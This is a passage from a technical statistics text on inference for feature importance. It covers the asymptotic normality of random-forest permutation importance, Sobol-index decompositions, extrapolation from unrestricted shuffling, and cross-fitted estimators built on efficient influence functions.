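The intervals also require the importance to have a limiting distribution, as subsampling theory does, and Ishwaran and Lu further assume that this distribution is normal. They could check this only by simulation. With 2,500 observations and 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the standardised importances typically differed from the normal value of 1.645 by only 0.02.

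### The central limit theorem

Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure*, supply a proof. They assume that the regression function is a sum of one-feature functions, $m(X) = m_1(X_1) + \dots + m_p(X_p)$. Shuffling $X_j$ then changes only the $j$th term. If $X'_j$ is the replacement value, the permutation importance at the true regression function is

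$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(m_j(X_j) - m_j(X'_j))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(m_j(X_j)\big),$$

because the two values are independent and have the same distribution. For a linear term $\alpha_j X_j$ this is the formula $2\alpha_j^2\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ from the first section.

The proof is difficult because the trees' importances are not independent. Every row is out-of-bag for many trees and a training row for the rest, and the proof separates these two roles.

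It begins by replacing every fitted tree with the true function $m$, so the importance from one tree no longer depends on training, only on the tree's $\gamma$ out-of-bag rows and their shuffle. The forest's importance becomes an average of one fixed function over many subsets of the data. Such an average is called a *U-statistic* if it covers all subsets of a given size, and an incomplete U-statistic if it covers a random selection of them. Although the subsets overlap, in large samples the average behaves like a sum of independent contributions from the rows, so it has a normal limit.

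Let $g_i$ be $m_j(X_{ij})$ minus its mean. Row $i$ affects the importance through its own prediction and again when the permutation moves its feature value to another row. Up to a constant, these effects sum to $2g_i^2 + 2g_i\varepsilon_i$, which has variance $4\,\mathrm{Var}(g^2) + 4\sigma^2\mathrm{Var}(g)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. In the running example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, this variance is $8 + 4 = 12$, matching the 12 in the test-set variance $(12 + 8/B)/n$. The appendix by Föge and colleagues has $16\sigma^2\mathrm{Var}(g)$ instead of $4\sigma^2\mathrm{Var}(g)$ because of errors in expanding the square. Their conclusion still holds because it needs only a positive variance, but a standard error based on the formula needs the correct coefficient.

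Using a theorem of Peng, Coleman and Mentch on incomplete U-statistics, they obtain

$$\frac{\hat I_j - I_j}{\sqrt{\gamma^2\zeta_1/n + \zeta/M}} \;\to\; N(0, 1).$$

Here $\gamma^2\zeta_1$ is the variance of a row's contribution, $\zeta$ is the variance of the importance from a single tree, and $M$ is the expected number of trees. The last step, which needs the strongest conditions, is to put the fitted trees back and show that the difference between them and $m$ is negligible compared with the denominator.

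Föge and colleagues then simulate 1,000 datasets of 2,500 observations, with ten independent uniform features and forests of 500 trees. They compare the distribution of the standardised importances with a normal curve for four regression functions. The fit is close for an additive polynomial and for two non-additive functions, the sine of a weighted sum and a mixture of a sine and a polynomial. It fails for a function with three products of features, where the importances have lighter tails than the normal curve. When they replace bounded noise with normal noise, the importances for the sine function also deviate somewhat from the normal curve.

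Plots of standardised values check the shape of a distribution, but a confidence interval must also be centred correctly. Föge and colleagues present the theorem as a theoretical step, and their simulations do not measure coverage.

### The conditions and ordinary forests

Several conditions seem to be there to make the proof easier. The number of trees has to be random, as if a separate coin toss decided whether to grow a tree for each possible subset of the data, whereas every software package fixes the number in advance. Each shuffle has to move every row, but using ordinary shuffles instead made no visible difference in the simulations. The regression function and the noise have to be bounded.

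The theorem also covers only trees grown on samples drawn without replacement, and the sampling method can affect the results. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* simulated uninformative features that differed in their number of categories. Forests grown on bootstrap samples were biased toward the features with more categories. One type of forest avoided this bias, but only when it sampled without replacement.

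Analysts often choose forests because they expect interactions, so additivity is harder to accept. The theorem also excludes features of zero importance, because every contribution $g_i$ is then zero and the limiting distribution is degenerate.

The most restrictive condition concerns how many rows each tree leaves out. Let $a$ be the number of rows that train each tree, so that $\gamma = n - a$. The theorem requires

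$$\frac{M\,\gamma\,\log^2(a)\,\log(ap)}{a^{\phi}} \to 0,$$

where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when single splits explain more. If the best split of any rectangular cell removes at least a share $\lambda$ of the variance of $m$ within it, then $\phi = -\log_2(1-\lambda)/(1 - \log_2(1-\lambda))$.

If the regression function is a sum of ten equally weighted linear terms, each feature contributes a tenth of the variance in a cell with equal sides. The best split halves one side, which removes three-quarters of that feature's contribution, so $\lambda$ is at most 0.075 and $\phi$ is about 0.10. With a billion training rows, $a^\phi$ is about 8, while the product of the logarithms alone is nearly 10,000. The ratio that should approach zero is therefore still above 1,000, even for one tree with one out-of-bag row.

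Föge and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is quite restrictive and that the usual practice of training each tree on about 63 per cent of the rows violates it. The condition holds if the number of trees and the number of out-of-bag rows both grow only as powers of $\log n$. If both grow as $(\log n)^2$, a forest for 2,500 observations would have about 61 trees, each leaving out about 61 rows, whereas a default forest has 500 trees, each leaving out about 920. In their simulation each tree left out a third of the rows, so even the additive polynomial did not meet the condition. The close fit in that case suggests that normality holds more widely than the theorem guarantees.

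The condition is so strict because trees approach the true function slowly, at a rate governed by $\phi$, and their error must stay small compared with the standard error. The condition keeps the standard error large by forcing $M\gamma$, the total number of out-of-bag predictions, to become a vanishing fraction of $n$, so the estimate uses hardly any of the data for evaluation. *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) applies the same kind of U-statistic theorem to forests that predict quantiles, and its proof also requires the forest's bias to vanish faster than its standard error.

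A default forest uses every row for evaluation, so its standard error is small and it lacks that protection. The formula also omits the variation from training, which for least squares was as large as the variation from testing. For a default forest, an interval from the formula would probably be too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Ishwaran and Lu's subsampling at least includes training variation, because it regrows the whole forest each time. It seems the better choice in practice, and the theorem partly supports its normal approximation.

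### Three components of the limit

The theorem also requires independent features. Bénard and colleagues drop that requirement, along with additivity, and prove that the importance converges. They do not prove a normal limit. Their value for the tree-by-tree version is $\mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m(X'))^2]$, where $X'$ is $X$ with an independent draw in place of $X_j$. Once the other features are known, $m(X)$ and $m(X')$ are independent. Their expected squared difference is therefore the sum of their two variances and the squared difference between their means:

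$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(X') \mid X_{-j})\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[m(X') \mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first component is the total Sobol index. The second is the same index computed as if $X_j$ were independent of the other features, so a feature can score highly on it even if the others nearly determine its value. The third measures how much shuffling $X_j$ changes the average prediction for given values of the other features. It is zero when the features are independent, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

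In the running example, with a correlation of 0.9, the components are 0.19, 1 and 0.81, which again add up to 2. With correlation $\rho$ they are $1 - \rho^2$, 1 and $\rho^2$. Stronger correlation moves importance from the first component to the third and leaves the total unchanged. The same happens for every additive function, because the total is always $2\,\mathrm{Var}(m_j(X_j))$. So the target of Föge and colleagues remains correct for correlated features as long as there are no interactions, even though their proof of normality does not cover correlated features.

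When features interact, the total can be very misleading. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five normal features. The outcome is $1.5X_1X_2$ plus noise when $X_3$ is positive, and $X_4X_5$ plus noise when $X_3$ is negative. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation 0.9, $X_4$ and $X_5$ have correlation 0.6, and the other pairs are uncorrelated. The table gives the values for 3,000 observations and 300 trees, averaged over ten repetitions. All values are shares of the variance of $Y$, and permutation importance is halved to make it comparable.

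| Feature | Total Sobol index | Permutation importance, limit | Permutation importance, forest | Sobol-MDA, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| $X_4$ and $X_5$ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.08 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

$X_1$ adds little once $X_2$ is known, and the two have the lowest total Sobol indices, but they have the highest permutation importance in the limit. The forest's scores are also far from their limits. The score for $X_1$ is 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across repetitions. This score is about twenty standard deviations below its limit of 0.64, so an interval based on that spread would miss the limit.

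The last column shows the Sobol-MDA, a replacement that Bénard and colleagues propose. It estimates the total Sobol index from an existing forest, without regrowing it or giving any row an artificial value. To remove $X_j$ from a tree, the method sends each row down both branches wherever the tree splits on that feature, so a row can reach several leaves. The prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that reach the same set of leaves. The score is the resulting rise in the forest's out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of $Y$.

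Bénard and colleagues also test the Sobol-MDA on 200 features in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and one relevant feature in each. The Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features highest in 90 per cent of runs. The whole-forest version of permutation importance did so in 33 per cent, and the tree-by-tree version never did. Nor did the estimator of Williamson and colleagues, which also targets the total Sobol index. Bénard and colleagues attribute that estimator's failure to the extra variance from its repeated splitting of the data. They prove that the Sobol-MDA converges to the total Sobol index but give no standard error for the estimate.

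### Predictions where there are no data

The gap between 0.64 and 0.24 has a separate cause. Bénard and colleagues assume in their proofs that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring, so a large enough sample eventually fills the feature space. Real samples leave parts of that space empty, and shuffling a feature makes the model predict in those parts.

Hooker and Mentch show the effect in a linear simulation with ten uniform features and very little noise. Features $X_1$ to $X_5$ all have a coefficient of 1, and the other coefficients range from 0 to 1.5. Only $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated. Hooker and Mentch fit random forests, neural networks and linear models to 2,000 observations and rank the features by permutation importance. Without correlation, all the models give the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, $X_1$ and $X_2$ rank above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$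 in the forests and neural networks, and often above $X_9$, whose coefficient is 1.2. The linear models still give the correct order. In a variant where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have coefficients of only 0.8, larger samples reduce the error under strong correlation, but the two features still rank too high with 5,000 observations.

A smaller example shows how the error arises. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, with an irrelevant $X_2$ that has correlation 0.9 with $X_1$. The 200 training points lie near the diagonal of a square, and shuffling $X_2$ spreads the evaluation points over the whole square. There are no training points in the corner where $X_1$ is large and $X_2$ is small, so each tree's leaf for that corner extends to one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on its splits. Some trees predict the high outcomes found where both features are large, and others predict the low outcomes found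 where both are small. The forest averages these predictions, so its prediction in the corner depends on both features. Shuffling $X_2$ therefore changes the prediction, and the irrelevant feature gets a positive importance.

Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from this process, and their predictions varied much more in the corners without data than near the diagonal. This variation also raises the loss after shuffling.

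On hourly bike rentals with 14 features, they compared out-of-bag importance with the loss after shuffling a feature and retraining the forest. Temperature ranked high on the first measure and quite low on the second. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) extended the argument in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, whose subtitle gives the conclusion: "variable importance requires at least one more model".

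### Restricted shuffles

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, a 2024 paper competition submission by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, proposes three ways to keep the evaluation points near the data. The first is a form of conditional sampling. The analyst converts each feature to a normal scale by matching quantiles, then fits an additional model that regresses the converted $X_j$ on the other converted features. The analyst shuffles the residuals, adds them to the predictions and converts the result back to the original scale. If the features are jointly normal after the conversion, a condition called a Gaussian copula, the new points have the same distribution as the real ones.

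Their second method uses the same conversion but replaces the feature with a *knockoff*, an artificial copy built to preserve the dependence among the features. The third method moves each value only to the ends of a short interval around it and measures how much the prediction changes.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. With a correlation of 0.9, twice the total Sobol index of $X_1$ is 0.033, against 0.167 for independent features. Unrestricted shuffling gave values near 0.167 for linear models and neural networks, and higher values for random forests. The residual and knockoff methods came close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks, with more variation for forests. The interval method worked less well. One version gave values far from the truth, and the other treated $X_1$ and $X_2$ as if they were uncorrelated.

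Restricting the shuffle removes any extrapolation errors, but it also changes the target to twice the total Sobol index, which accounts for at least part of the drop from 0.167 to 0.033. The true function in this simulation is linear, so a linear model predicts well even in the empty corners, and 0.167 is very nearly its correct permutation importance. Only the forest's excess over 0.167 is clearly an error.

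The Boston Housing data, 506 records of house values with 13 features, give a clearer case of extrapolation. A linear regression with all pairwise interactions predicts well on test data, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots without restriction raises the model's mean squared error by about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so the model then does far worse than a constant guess. The residual method reduces the importance of this feature to 0.72, and the knockoff method reduces it to 54. The two methods have the same purpose, so this large difference shows how much the measured importance depends on how the analyst generates the replacement values. The random forest is much less affected than the other models, probably because its predictions are averages of observed outcomes and cannot leave their range.

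### The case for plain shuffling

These criticisms are strongest when an analyst wants to learn about the population. When the aim is to describe a fixed model, extrapolation is part of the model's behavior. The forest in the two-feature example does respond to the irrelevant $X_2$ in the empty corners, so the positive importance of $X_2$ is correct for that forest.

Unrestricted shuffling can also reveal that a model relies on a feature when restricted shuffling does not. Borgonovo and colleagues note that under squared loss, the unrestricted index of a model that predicts perfectly is zero only if the model ignores the feature. Restricted importance can be almost zero even for a feature that the model relies on heavily, if the other features nearly determine it. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode would therefore do better with the unrestricted version.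 Despite their criticism, Bénard and colleagues consider permutation importance quite relevant for ranking features for interpretation when there are no interactions, because it does not penalise a feature for being correlated with others.

This defence works better when importance is used to tell whether a model uses a feature than when it is used to measure how much the feature matters. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy status as features, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The size of the importance then depends partly on predictions that no one will ever request. The 220 in the Boston data comes mostly from unrealistic rows like these, and would be a poor guide to how the regression handles real houses.

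An analyst who wants to describe a fixed forest can avoid most of the theory in this section. With a separate test set, the analyst can compute an interval from row-by-row loss differences, corrected for shuffling within the test set, without assuming independent features or an additive function. Out-of-bag importance is less suitable because it averages the scores of single trees, while the model in use is the whole forest.

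## Importance as lost predictive accuracy: efficient influence functions and cross-fitting

The total Sobol index measures how much a feature matters in the population, whereas an interval for one fixed forest describes only that forest. Estimating the index takes two regressions, $m$ with the feature and $m_{-j}$ without it, and a learning algorithm will estimate both with slight errors. Williamson and colleagues proved that an analyst can ignore these errors when computing the interval, provided the errors shrink fast enough as the sample grows. The proof does not depend on which algorithm produced the regressions.

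### Predictiveness with and without a feature

Williamson and colleagues start from a measure of predictiveness, $V(f, P)$, which is higher the better a function $f$ predicts the outcome when data come from the distribution $P$. Let $f_0$ be the function of all the features with the highest predictiveness, and $f_{0,-j}$ the best function that ignores $X_j$. The importance of $X_j$ is

$$\psi_j = V(f_0, P) - V(f_{0,-j}, P).$$

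They work through four choices of $V$. The last three are for outcomes coded 0 or 1, and $\pi$ is the share of ones.

- **$R^2$**: $1 - \mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.
- **Deviance**: $1 - \dfrac{\mathbb{E}[Y\log f(X) + (1-Y)\log(1-f(X))]}{\pi\log\pi + (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)}$, the share of a constant prediction's log loss that $f$ removes.
- **Accuracy**: $\mathbb{P}(f(X) = Y)$.
- **AUC**, the area under the ROC curve: the probability that $f$ is higher for a random case with $Y = 1$ than for a random case with $Y = 0$.

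The regression function $m$ is a best predictor under $R^2$, deviance and AUC. Under accuracy, the best rule predicts 1 whenever $m(x)$ exceeds one half. With $R^2$, a feature's importance is its total Sobol index divided by the variance of $Y$. In the running example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, each feature's importance is $0.19/4.8 = 0.040$.

A feature can have zero importance under some of the four measures and positive importance under others. Suppose the only feature is a fair coin flip, and $Y = 1$ with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.6 after tails.

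| Measure | With the coin | Without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Deviance | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| AUC, counting ties as half | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The coin is informative, but the best guess is 1 whichever way it lands, so it adds nothing to accuracy.

Williamson's (2019) dissertation, *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance*, gives several properties of the $R^2$ version. It lies between 0 and 1, and is zero exactly when $Y$ is uncorrelated with every function of $X_j$ once the other features are known. It does not change if a feature is measured on a log scale or the outcome is measured in different units. The definition also applies to groups of features, which helps when features are strongly correlated. For example, if two features are exact copies, each has zero importance on its own, but the pair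 can have high importance.

### Influence functions

The theory of these intervals rests on a simple fact about averages. If $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$, the error of the sample mean is

$$\bar Y - \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - \mu).$$

Each observation contributes $(Y_i - \mu)/n$ to the error of the sample mean. These contributions are independent with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the error is approximately normal with variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$.

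Most estimators are not averages, but in large samples many of them behave almost like one. Take the variance $\sigma^2$ of $Y$, estimated by the mean squared deviation from $\bar Y$. A little algebra gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - \bar Y)^2 - \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[(Y_i - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2\big] - (\bar Y - \mu)^2.$$

For 10,000 standard normal observations, the average on the right has a standard deviation of 0.014, while $(\bar Y - \mu)^2$ is typically about 0.0001. An analyst can therefore drop the squared term and treat the estimator's error as the average of $(Y_i - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2$.

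An estimator $\hat\psi$ with this property is *asymptotically linear*. Its error is

$$\hat\psi - \psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(Z_i) + \text{terms that shrink faster than } 1/\sqrt{n},$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$th observation and $\varphi$ has mean zero. The function $\varphi$ is the estimator's *influence function*. The standard error is the standard deviation of $\varphi(Z)$ divided by $\sqrt n$, so whoever knows the influence function can compute an interval.

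To find a target's influence function, a statistician moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the population to a point $z$ and differentiates the target with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. For the mean, the altered population has mean $(1-\epsilon)\mu + \epsilon z$, so the derivative is $z - \mu$. For the variance, the derivative is $(z-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2$. Both derivatives match the sums above.

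Estimators of the same target can have different influence functions, and the one with the smallest variance is the *efficient influence function*. Its variance limits how precise any regular estimator can be. Roughly, an estimator is regular if its error distribution stays the same when the population changes by too little for the data to detect. If the analyst makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, all regular estimators have the same influence function, and the derivative gives it directly.

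The variance example also illustrates the main idea for importance. Computing the variance requires estimating the mean, a nuisance parameter, but an error in the mean affects the result only through its square. This is because $\mu$ is the value of $c$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(Y - c)^2]$, and the curve is flat near its minimum. A centre that is wrong by 0.01 therefore raises the mean squared deviation by only 0.0001.

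The total Sobol index is a difference between two minimised losses. Moving a share of the population to a point $z = (x, y)$ changes the average losses, and it also changes the best predictors $m$ and $m_{-j}$. The change in the predictors contributes nothing to the derivative, because each of them minimises its own loss. That leaves

$$\varphi(z) = (y - m_{-j}(x_{-j}))^2 - (y - m(x))^2 - \psi_j.$$

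This is the difference in loss for one observation, minus its mean. Williamson writes the same function as $2(y-m)(m - m_{-j}) + (m - m_{-j})^2 - \psi_j$, which follows from splitting $y - m_{-j}$ into $(y - m) + (m - m_{-j})$ and expanding the square.

The influence functions for the other measures are also derived by treating the best predictors as known and differentiating. For accuracy, the influence function is a score minus $\psi_j$, where the score is 1 if only the full predictor is right, $-1$ if only the reduced one is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two predictors have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76, and exactly one of them is right in 12 per cent of cases. The variance is $0.12 - 0.04^2 = 0.118$, so with 1,000 observations the 95 per cent interval is $0.04 \pm 0.021$.

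### Three sources of error

The influence function treats $m$ and $m_{-j}$ as known. To see what happens when they are not, let $R(f)$ be the expected squared loss of a function $f$ and $\hat R(f)$ its average loss on the data. For a fitted regression $\hat m$, the error in the estimated loss splits into three parts:

$$\hat R(\hat m) - R(m) = \underbrace{\hat R(m) - R(m)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat m) - R(m)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat R(\hat m) - \hat R(m)\big] - \big[R(\hat m) - R(m)\big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

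Cancelling the repeated terms shows that this is an identity. The loss without the feature splits in the same way, and the error in the importance is the difference between the two.

The sampling error is the error that would remain if the analyst knew the regressions exactly. It contributes the average of the influence function over the data to the estimated importance. The fitting error is the extra loss in the population from using $\hat m$ instead of $m$. The remainder is the difference between this extra loss on the data and in the population. If the fitting error and the remainder both shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the sampling error dominates and the interval is the same as if the regressions were known.

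### The fitting error is quadratic

Under squared loss the fitting error has an exact formula:

$$R(\hat m) - R(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\big].$$

The cross term in the expansion vanishes because $Y - m(X)$ has mean zero for every value of $X$. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, apply the formula to both regressions. The importance of a fitted pair of models then differs from the total Sobol index by

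$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m_{-j} - m_{-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m - m)^2\big].$$

If both models are equally inaccurate, their errors cancel. If the full model is less accurate, which is common because it has more to learn, the estimated importance is too low.

The total Sobol index also equals $\mathbb{E}[(m - m_{-j})^2]$, so a more obvious estimator is the average squared difference between the two fitted models' predictions. It behaves much worse because it changes in direct proportion to a small error in $\hat m$. The error multiplies $m - m_{-j}$, which is not small. The two models from the first section, $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ and $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$, show the effect. The reduced model for both is $1.87x_2$, while the best reduced model is $1.9x_2$.

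| Full model | Its expected loss | Difference in expected loss | Mean squared difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ (the truth) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ | 1.018 | 0.173 | 0.321 |
| $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$ | 1.018 | 0.173 | 0.097 |

The two models' coefficients are off by 0.3 in opposite directions. The difference in loss barely changes and is the same for both models, while the squared difference in predictions is half the true value for one model and well above it for the other.

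A standard way to correct a biased plug-in estimator is to add the average of the estimated influence function, which is called the *one-step correction*. For the squared difference in predictions, the correction is the average of $2(Y - \hat m)(\hat m - \hat m_{-j})$. In the population, this equals $-0.148$ for the model $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, so the corrected value is $0.321 - 0.148 = 0.173$, the difference in loss. Williamson shows that correcting the squared difference gives exactly the difference in average losses in every sample, so an estimate computed from the losses needs no further correction. The cross-fitted algorithm in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) uses the squared difference plus its correction, divided by the variance of the outcome, and returns the same kind of estimate.

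Williamson compares the uncorrected and corrected estimators in a simulation with two independent features, uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the outcome

$$Y = X_1^2\left(X_1 + \tfrac{7}{5}\right) + \tfrac{25}{9}X_2^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The true $R^2$ importances are 0.158 and 0.342. The simulation uses 1,000 datasets at each sample size from 100 to 8,000, and fits the regressions with loess, a local smoothing method, using cross-validation to choose the amount of smoothing. The bias of the corrected estimator falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and its coverage approaches 95 per cent. The bias of the uncorrected estimator falls more slowly than that, so its coverage gets worse as the sample grows. Coverage also gets worse with a linear regression, because the true function is not linear. Removing the bias loses little precision, as the ratio of the two estimators' variances stays between about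 0.8 and 1.2.

The uncorrected estimator fails because cross-validation picks the amount of smoothing that predicts $Y$ best, which accepts some bias in the regression in exchange for less variance. This is a bad trade for estimating importance, because averaging over the data removes most of the variance anyway but leaves the bias. Computing each uncorrected interval in this simulation from 1,000 bootstrap samples did not help. Williamson sees little theoretical justification for the bootstrap here, and notes that subsampling may be valid but is hard to tune.

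For measures other than $R^2$, Williamson and colleagues assume that predictiveness is approximately quadratic near its maximum. For accuracy, this requires an extra condition. If $\hat m$ is within $\delta$ of $m$ everywhere, the fitted classifier can differ from the best guess only where $m$ is within $\delta$ of one half, and each such mistake lowers the chance of a correct prediction by at most $2\delta$. If the share of cases in that band is proportional to $\delta$, the total loss in accuracy is at most proportional to $\delta^2$. The argument does not hold if many cases have $m$ right at one half.

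It also fails for permutation importance. The regression function does not minimize the loss after shuffling, so errors in estimating the function affect that loss in direct proportion, and the plug-in estimate needs a correction.

### Cross-fitting and the remainder

Overfitting causes trouble in the remainder. For example, an algorithm that predicts the outcome of the nearest training point has zero loss on its own training data, because every point is its own nearest neighbour. That loss is still zero without $X_1$, so the estimated importance of $X_1$ is exactly zero, with a standard error of zero, however important $X_1$ is.

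One remedy is to restrict the algorithm. The *Donsker condition* requires that the set of functions the algorithm could return be simple enough that sample averages are close to population averages for all of them at once. Linear regressions with a fixed number of features satisfy it, as do functions whose total up-and-down movement stays below a fixed limit. The condition is often doubtful or false for deep trees, boosting and neural networks.

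Cross-fitting makes the condition unnecessary. The analyst

1. divides the data into $K$ folds of equal size, often five or ten;
2. fits $\hat m$ and $\hat m_{-j}$ on all the folds except one;
3. computes the difference in loss for each observation in the fold left out;
4. repeats this for every fold and averages the differences over all $n$ observations.

To see why this works, fix the training folds. The fitted functions are then fixed too, and the held-out observations are independent of them. Within a fold, the remainder is an average of $n/K$ independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is at most

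$$\frac{K}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{(Y - \hat m(X))^2 - (Y - m(X))^2\big\}^2\Big].$$

If $\hat m$ approaches $m$, however slowly, this expectation goes to zero and the remainder shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The argument does not depend on how complex $\hat m$ is. For the model $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ and 1,000 held-out observations, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.029 for the sampling error.

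Cross-fitting does not correct the importance estimate if the algorithm's predictions do not approach $m$. In large samples, for example, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts each held-out outcome with the outcome of a point that has almost the same features but its own independent noise. This doubles the loss, to 2 with $X_1$ and 2.38 without it, so the estimated importance converges to 0.38, twice the true value. Averaging over a number of neighbours that grows slowly with the sample size would fix this.

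The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 20 features and five folds, an analyst must fit 105 models, five for the full regression and five for each feature removed. Each model also trains on only 80 per cent of the data.

The folds share training data, but this does not invalidate the interval, because training errors affect the estimate only through their squares and through the remainder, and both become negligible. Naive refitting intervals were useless because the noise in each training row shifted the permutation importance in direct proportion, so every refit had the same error. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (Fava, 2026) describes the general principle that an analyst can ignore the dependence between folds if the fitted model's loss converges to a fixed function of the observation as the sample grows.

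The exception is when the two models being compared converge to the same predictor, as they do when a feature has zero importance. The difference in loss then shrinks towards zero, leaving mostly training noise, which may not stabilise. Fava proves that under certain conditions the average over two folds is still approximately normal, but its variance is $1 + \rho$ times the value for independent folds, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two folds' estimates. In simulations with random forests and neural networks, $\rho$ was never negative. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval to 89 per cent. Fava corrects the interval by estimating $\rho$ through resampling, but the corrected interval is for the average difference between the fitted models, not the population index. The proof requires each training point to affect mainly the predictions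 near it, a condition that can fail for parametric models such as linear regression.

### The conditions on the regressions

Williamson and colleagues prove one theorem without cross-fitting and one with it. In words, the conditions are:

- *A flat optimum.* Small errors in the predictor reduce predictiveness by at most a constant times their square.
- *Smooth dependence on the population.* For a fixed predictor, predictiveness changes smoothly as the distribution of the data changes. Average losses satisfy this automatically. $R^2$ needs an outcome that varies, and AUC needs both classes to occur.
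- *Fast regressions.* The root mean squared errors of $\hat m$ and $\hat m_{-j}$ both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.
- *Stable contributions.* The influence function computed with the fitted predictors approaches the one computed with the best predictors, in mean square.
- *Limited complexity.* The Donsker condition holds. Only the theorem without cross-fitting needs this.

The estimator is then asymptotically linear with the efficient influence function, so no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The usual interval also requires the variance to be positive, which rules out features of zero importance.

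The $n^{-1/4}$ rate arises because the fitting error is quadratic in the regression error. If the regression error shrinks exactly as $n^{-1/4}$, the fitting error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as the standard error, and the bias stays a fixed fraction of the interval's width however large the sample. A faster rate makes the bias negligible relative to the width. A later proof in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) follows the cross-fitting theorem and assumes the same rate.

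This sounds lenient, since a linear regression with the right terms converges at $n^{-1/2}$. For flexible methods it depends on the number of features and the smoothness of the regression function. If the function of $d$ features has $s$ derivatives, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}.$$

This shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $4s > 2s + d$, that is, if $s > d/2$. The next table is for a function with two derivatives and an error that shrinks at the best guaranteed rate. The third column gives the factor by which the ratio of fitting error to standard error changes when the sample grows a thousandfold.

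| Features | Best rate with two derivatives | Change in the ratio with 1,000 times the data | Derivatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-0.40}$ | × 0.13 | more than 0.5 |
| 3 | $n^{-0.29}$ | × 0.61 | more than 1.5 |
| 4 | $n^{-0.25}$ | × 1 | more than 2 |
| 10 | $n^{-0.14}$ | × 4.4 | more than 5 |
| 20 | $n^{-0.08}$ | × 10 | more than 10 |

With ten features and two derivatives, more data make the interval less reliable, because it narrows faster than its centre approaches the truth.

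These are worst cases over all functions of a given smoothness, and real regression functions often have more structure. If $m$ is a sum of smooth functions of single features, an additive model can reach the one-feature rate for any fixed number of features. Williamson names generalised additive models as a flexible method that can meet the condition. But the condition applies to both regressions, and removing a feature can destroy the additive structure. When $m = m_1(X_1) + \dots + m_p(X_p)$, the regression without $X_j$ contains the term $\mathbb{E}[m_j(X_j) \mid X_{-j}]$. If the features are correlated, this term can be a complicated function of all the other features, and an additive model may never converge to it.

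Williamson's dissertation also points out that fitting the two regressions separately makes no use of the fact that $m_{-j}(X_{-j})$ is the mean of $m(X)$ given $X_{-j}$. It therefore recommends regressing $Y$ on all the features first and then regressing the fitted values $\hat m(X)$ on $X_{-j}$. For the first step it suggests an ensemble of several algorithms. Choosing the combination by cross-validation keeps the analyst from relying on a single algorithm that suits the data badly.

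An analyst cannot confirm the rate from a single dataset, because it describes what happens as the sample grows, but can sometimes detect a violation. If one algorithm's held-out loss is 0.05 lower than another's, the worse algorithm has a fitting error of about 0.05 or more, apart from sampling noise. When the standard error of the importance is 0.03, that error is too large to ignore unless the reduced model has a similar error to offset it. Similar losses across algorithms are weaker evidence that the rate holds, because the algorithms can all be far from the best predictor.

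### The interval for two correlated features

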